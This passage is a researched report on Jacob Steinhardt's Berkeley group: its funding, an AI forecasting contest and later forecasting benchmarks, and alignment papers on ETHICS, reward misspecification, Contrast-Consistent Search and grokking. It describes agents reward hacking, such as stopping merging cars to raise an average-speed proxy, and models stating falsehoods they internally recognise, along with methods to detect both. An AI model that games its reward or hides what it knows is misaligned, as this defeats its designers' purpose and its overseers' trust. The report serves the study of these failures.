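Steinhardt saw the first year's results as a worrying sign that safety was improving slowly while capabilities advanced quickly, because robust accuracy was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. He may be right, but the contest is weak evidence for this. The shortfall was under four points, fell within the credible interval, and came from one benchmark of small images. The results could also reflect a difference between language and vision. Both large surprises came from language models, while the two vision benchmarks, one for capability and one for robustness, finished close to their forecasts. The group would have needed a safety benchmark for language models to separate the two explanations.

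One could also object that nobody had tied the forecasts to a decision. Neither Steinhardt nor Open Philanthropy named a grant, a research plan or a policy that would change if MATH reached 50% rather than 13%. Without such a link, even an accurate forecast may have little value. Lifland's experience partly supports this objection. The MATH result helped persuade him to bring forward his median date for transformative AI to about 2050, but he said he was generally confused about how to turn benchmark scores into such estimates.

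The contest changed some people's expectations. Steinhardt called the 2021 forecasts "a big update", and at least one XPT participant cited the first year's results as a warning against underestimating progress. Repeating the contest also gave his students practice in making forecasts that could turn out wrong. These benefits are modest, but they do not depend on how good the original forecasts were.

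The contest does not show that forecasters always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy later reviewed the 111 questions in its broader Metaculus tournament, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. The review broke down accuracy by subject, number of forecasters and time horizon, which would not have been possible with the contest's four benchmarks. It also cited a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. The contest's errors were much larger, but they came from a much narrower set of questions.

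### Who paid for the contest

Steinhardt confirmed in a forum comment that Open Philanthropy had funded the forecasts. Another commenter had found no matching grant in his name, and Steinhardt guessed that this was because the funder had paid Hypermind directly. His account fits the $147,180 contract of March 2021, which is otherwise linked to the contest only by its date and subject. The six prize pools totaled $30,000, about a fifth of the contract, so if the contract paid for this contest, most of the money must have gone to something other than prizes.

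Steinhardt also guessed that the funding mainly led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, a company known for its superforecasters. If so, the contest would have happened without the money, which may not have improved it. Looking back, he said that the contest's forecasters did not seem especially good at AI questions, or were not trying hard enough, but he added that the AI-focused forecasters he consulted separately were also surprised.

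### From human forecasters to machines

In 2022 the group also released Autocast, a benchmark for training and testing AI systems on forecasting world events. At the time, these systems were much worse at forecasting than people. Steinhardt pointed out that AI systems had also been much worse than people on the MATH benchmark a year earlier, and he hoped that very good machine forecasters would help people prepare for future events.

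Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang, Chen Yueh-Han and Steinhardt followed it with *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). Their system searches for relevant news, has language models produce several forecasts and combines them. It came close to the combined forecasts of people on competitive platforms but did not generally match them. This was a considerable advance on models from 2023. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which builds directly on the Berkeley system, reports that those earlier models were often overconfident and did about as well as random guessing.

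Such claims are hard to check with questions about the past. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes two main problems. Information from after the forecast date can leak into the test, for example through a search result updated since then, so a system may be reporting an outcome it has effectively seen. A good score may also reflect an unrepresentative set of questions. The best test is to collect forecasts on open questions and wait for the answers, which takes longer but prevents leaks.

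*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions about events whose outcomes are unknown when a system submits its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, and it is probably the benchmark that Open Philanthropy paid the institute $100,000 to develop with Steinhardt's lab. Language models had passed human performance on many other benchmarks, but at first they did less well on this one.

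By 2026 AI models' forecasts were close enough to superforecasters' that people disputed the comparison. Hatch wrote *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* for Good Judgment in reply to claims that machines were closing in on the best human forecasters. He objected that the superforecasters' predictions on ForecastBench were two years old and that today's models answer entirely different questions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* raised the concern that the benchmark may understate the models' skill, since it compares one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The median of a crowd usually beats most of the crowd's members, so a model could lose to the median and still be better than a typical superforecaster.

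AI forecasting has probably improved mostly because the underlying models got better. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding, meaning the search and other software built around a model, helps about as much as nine months of improvement in the models. The 2024 Berkeley system was largely scaffolding, so newer models would have overtaken it fairly quickly even without its methods.

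## What the alignment research tried and found

Four papers cover the main tasks in the group's alignment research: teaching models what people value, finding when a wrong objective does harm, reading what a model represents as true, and working out how a network computes its answers. Only the paper on wrong objectives lists Open Philanthropy as a supporter of Steinhardt himself. None mentions the shared computing cluster, and two came out before Open Philanthropy funded the cluster.

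### Teaching models human values

The ETHICS benchmark has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, each of which asks a model to predict an ordinary moral judgement:

- whether the narrator of a story clearly should not have acted as they did (commonsense morality)
- whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable (justice)
- whether an excuse is good enough to override a request, or a duty really belongs to a role (deontology)
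- whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour (virtue ethics)
- which of two situations is more pleasant (utilitarianism)

Dan Hendrycks co-led the work with Collin Burns, who was then at Columbia University. They paid crowdworkers to write most of the scenarios, had other workers relabel them, and threw out those on which people disagreed. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

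The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% after training on ETHICS examples. Guessing would average 24.2%, because in three parts of ETHICS a model gets credit only if it classifies every example in a related group correctly. On a harder test, which the team filtered to reduce superficial cues, the model averaged 47.9%, so some of its success on the ordinary test may have come from the wording rather than the moral content.

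Even a high score on the harder test would show only that a model can predict moral judgements, an ability that would also be useful to a deceptive system. A model can also rank most outcomes correctly and still have strange values. RoBERTa-large ranked 79.5% of the ordinary utilitarian pairs correctly, but it rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* presents the dataset as a way to measure ethical knowledge, and as too small to instil it.

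The judgements also came from a narrow group, English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels, so the difference was small on these uncontroversial cases, but it would presumably be larger on the divisive subjects the team avoided.

The subjects listed for the 2019 grant also included aggregating preferences. ETHICS mostly avoids this, since its builders removed the cases where people disagreed. They also collected about 1,000 contentious stories to test whether models could tell them from clear-cut ones. Given one story of each kind, the best model rated the contentious one as more uncertain 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the four papers covers how to combine the two sides' preferences into a decision, which would take much more than detecting that they disagree.

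### Finding when a wrong objective does harm

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy for it, and the agent may raise the proxy in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan (then at Caltech), Kush Bhatia (at Berkeley) and Steinhardt asked whether the effects of a misspecified reward get worse as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments, trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, and scored them on the true reward. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the environment.

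| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as agents grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No harm |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Sudden drop |
| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | No harm |
| COVID policy | Political cost ignored | Sudden drop |
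| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No harm |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting | No harm |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Fell, without a sudden drop |

In the third traffic case, the agent controls cars that are joining a highway. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and a tenth wants to merge. If merging slows all ten to 25, the average speed is 25. If the tenth car stops on the ramp instead, the average is (9 × 30 + 0) ÷ 10 = 27, so the proxy, average speed, improves even though that car never joins the highway. In the simulator, small agents merged their cars, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp.

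Comparing the proxy and true rewards beforehand would have given the designers little warning. The two were positively correlated in most of the environments, including some where hacking occurred, and the correlation was higher early in training than at the end. Kinds of capability other than size also mattered. With the Atari proxy that underweighted smooth movement, making agents larger did not lower the true reward, but training them longer eventually did.

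Three of the four sudden drops in the table happened in the same traffic simulator, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. The glucose result also depends on a debatable choice of true reward. Larger agents did better at protecting the patient from dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the team took the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. The traffic results are more convincing because a car that doesn't join the road is clearly undesirable.

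Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared an agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. In the best result, a detector gave a randomly chosen bad agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one 88.9% of the time. But every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, which is not much better than guessing.

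According to the acknowledgement, Open Philanthropy and an NSF award supported Steinhardt, and a JP Morgan fellowship supported Bhatia. It lists no funder for Pan. The 2019 grant is the most likely source of the Open Philanthropy money, because it was in its third year and the earlier $2,351 contract was for a different subject. Of the four papers, this one is the most likely to be an output of the grant, though the acknowledgement doesn't show that the grant paid either student.

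### Reading what a model represents as true

A language model can produce a false statement even when its internal activity contains the information needed to recognise it as false. It may, for instance, be imitating a common mistake or telling its human raters what they want to hear. Burns and colleagues looked for a way to extract that information without giving the method the correct answers. Burns, by then at Berkeley, led the work jointly with Haotian Ye of Peking University. Their collaborators were Dan Klein and Steinhardt, both at Berkeley.

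Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It records the model's internal activations for both and subtracts the average for each answer, which removes most of the trace of the words themselves. It then fits a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives the statement a probability of p and its negation a probability of q, the loss to minimise is:

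(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises indecision. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the terms are 0.01 and 0.09, for a loss of 0.10. The loss needs both terms. With only the first, a probe that gives 0.5 to everything would have a loss of 0, even though it doesn't separate true statements from false ones. The second term raises that loss to 0.25. If the second term were used alone, a probe could get a loss of 0 by giving both statements a probability of 0. The first term raises that loss to 1.

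The table compares CCS with the model's zero-shot answers, which it gives directly without first seeing worked examples. The team adjusted the zero-shot answers so that each model gave both possible answers equally often. The last column shows results for a probe trained with the correct answers, as a rough ceiling. All figures are average accuracy over ten datasets.

| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained on correct answers |
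|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain of four points would be about two points without T5. The average also leaves out a sixth model, T0, which had trained on most of the datasets. CCS was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, which matters if the aim is to find something stable inside the model. When the team put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. The team noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, and the result isn't clear evidence that the model represented the right answers while giving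 wrong ones.

CCS also does not determine which end of its scale means "true", since swapping the two leaves the loss unchanged. The team reported whichever labelling was more accurate, and outlined a way to choose between them without correct answers. They did not test models that were actively lying, where such a method would be most useful.

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in the required way. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this requirement. Suppose a probe gives p = 1 and q = 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and p = 0 and q = 1 otherwise. Its loss is 0 on every question, even though its outputs have nothing to do with truth.

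The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, so the critics ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, or chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly instead. In a more realistic test, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's. A standard statistical technique that ignores consistency made similar predictions to CCS, which suggests that the CCS loss had little effect on the predictions.

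The critique's main point, that consistency doesn't single out truth, is convincing. It leaves open how often CCS finds truth in practice, and the probes did well on ordinary prompts. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge another possible explanation for the Alice result, which is that the probes may have detected only whether the two opinions in the prompt matched, without representing anything about Alice's beliefs.

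Burns had anticipated part of this objection in a December 2022 post. He suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be many, because predicting internet text requires a model to keep track of what many different people believe, but neither side counted the features.

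Later work has mostly been unfavorable to CCS. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which tries to improve the method, accepts that the consistency property should hold for any binary feature. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a newer method that also needs no correct answers scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, against 63.0% for CCS. It also scored 10 points higher than CCS on a mathematics benchmark and 15 points higher on the Alpaca benchmark. The comparison favored CCS by using its best result from any layer of the network. Still, higher benchmark accuracy doesn't show that the newer method can tell a model's knowledge from a character's opinion.

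Burns's Open Philanthropy fellowship supported the paper, and the acknowledgement also thanks Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for "resources early on in the project".

### Explaining how a network works

The sudden drops in the traffic simulator raise the question of whether anything inside a network changes beforehand. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) cited the reward study as a reason to look for such changes. Their paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to get new ones right.

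They trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to do addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. The training data covered 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered those perfectly but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data.

The network turned out to add by rotating around a circle. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. The network does this in three steps:

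1. It converts each number to the sine and cosine of an angle.
2. It combines these, using the standard trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of the sum.
3. It scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is largest when c is correct.

With 113 positions, one slow rotation would barely distinguish neighbouring answers, because they would be only about 3 degrees apart. The network therefore used five faster rotations and added their scores. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

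Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the network. Removing the five rotation frequencies from its output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else improved it, cutting the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. These results are much stronger evidence than finding a pattern that resembles the algorithm, because they show that the network depends on the pattern.

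Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training using only those frequencies. The rotation mechanism had grown gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while accuracy on new examples stayed low. The abrupt improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

The researchers could detect the warning sign only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. They couldn't predict when the jump would come, and their measures were specific to this task, so nobody could yet have used this work to predict when the traffic agent would start stopping cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

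Most of the work came from outside Berkeley. Neel Nanda, an independent researcher, worked out the algorithm and found the main progress measures. Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith, also independent, contributed early findings and experiments. Lawrence Chan, at Berkeley, shaped the writing and tested whether the results held for other small networks. Steinhardt edited, gave feedback and suggested presenting the work in terms of progress measures. The acknowledgement lists no funder, and networks this small hardly needed a computing cluster. Nanda gave most credit to the mentorship he received at Anthropic.

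### The group's work since 2025

The recent alignment papers listed in ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* include one with Erik Jones and Anca Dragan on how adversaries can misuse combinations of models that are each safe. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt returned to reading a model's internal activity. They trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, such as what that model assumes about the user. Unlike CCS, this method uses training examples with known answers, but it can answer a much wider range of questions.

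Other researchers built directly on *LatentQA* in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They trained on a more varied set of tasks, on the grounds that earlier work had used and tested the approach only in narrow settings.

It is unclear whether any of these papers used the computing that Open Philanthropy funded in May 2025. The original *LatentQA* experiments probably did not, since they date from 2024, though they could have used the cluster funded in March 2022. The paper with Jones and Dragan appeared at a conference in the summer of 2025, so most of that work must also have come before the May 2025 award.

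Pan began as a co-author at Caltech and is now one of Steinhardt's main collaborators on interpretability. Hendrycks left for the Center for AI Safety.

Steinhardt runs Transluce, a nonprofit he founded with Sarah Schwettmann. Its aims follow closely from the group's earlier research. Their founding letter, *Introducing Transluce*, proposed letting users search for cases where a model's internal features relate to deception but its output does not. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) set out a plan to train one AI system on many experiments on another, so that it can answer questions about the second system's behaviour, such as whether that system is reward hacking or has an objective it wouldn't admit to.

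Transluce also investigates real incidents. Its *Research* page includes a September 2026 report on AI agents that targeted American and Canadian government websites. The organisation's independence matters more in this work than in studies of simulated traffic. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of Anthropic gave 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue and employees of OpenAI another 6%, all from their personal holdings. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves, and its policy rules out giving any funder editorial control.

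It is hard to credit Open Philanthropy's Berkeley grants with Transluce's research in particular. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes Steinhardt's 2023 fellowship project as building AI systems that help to understand other AI systems, which matches that research much more closely than anything in the description of the 2019 grant.
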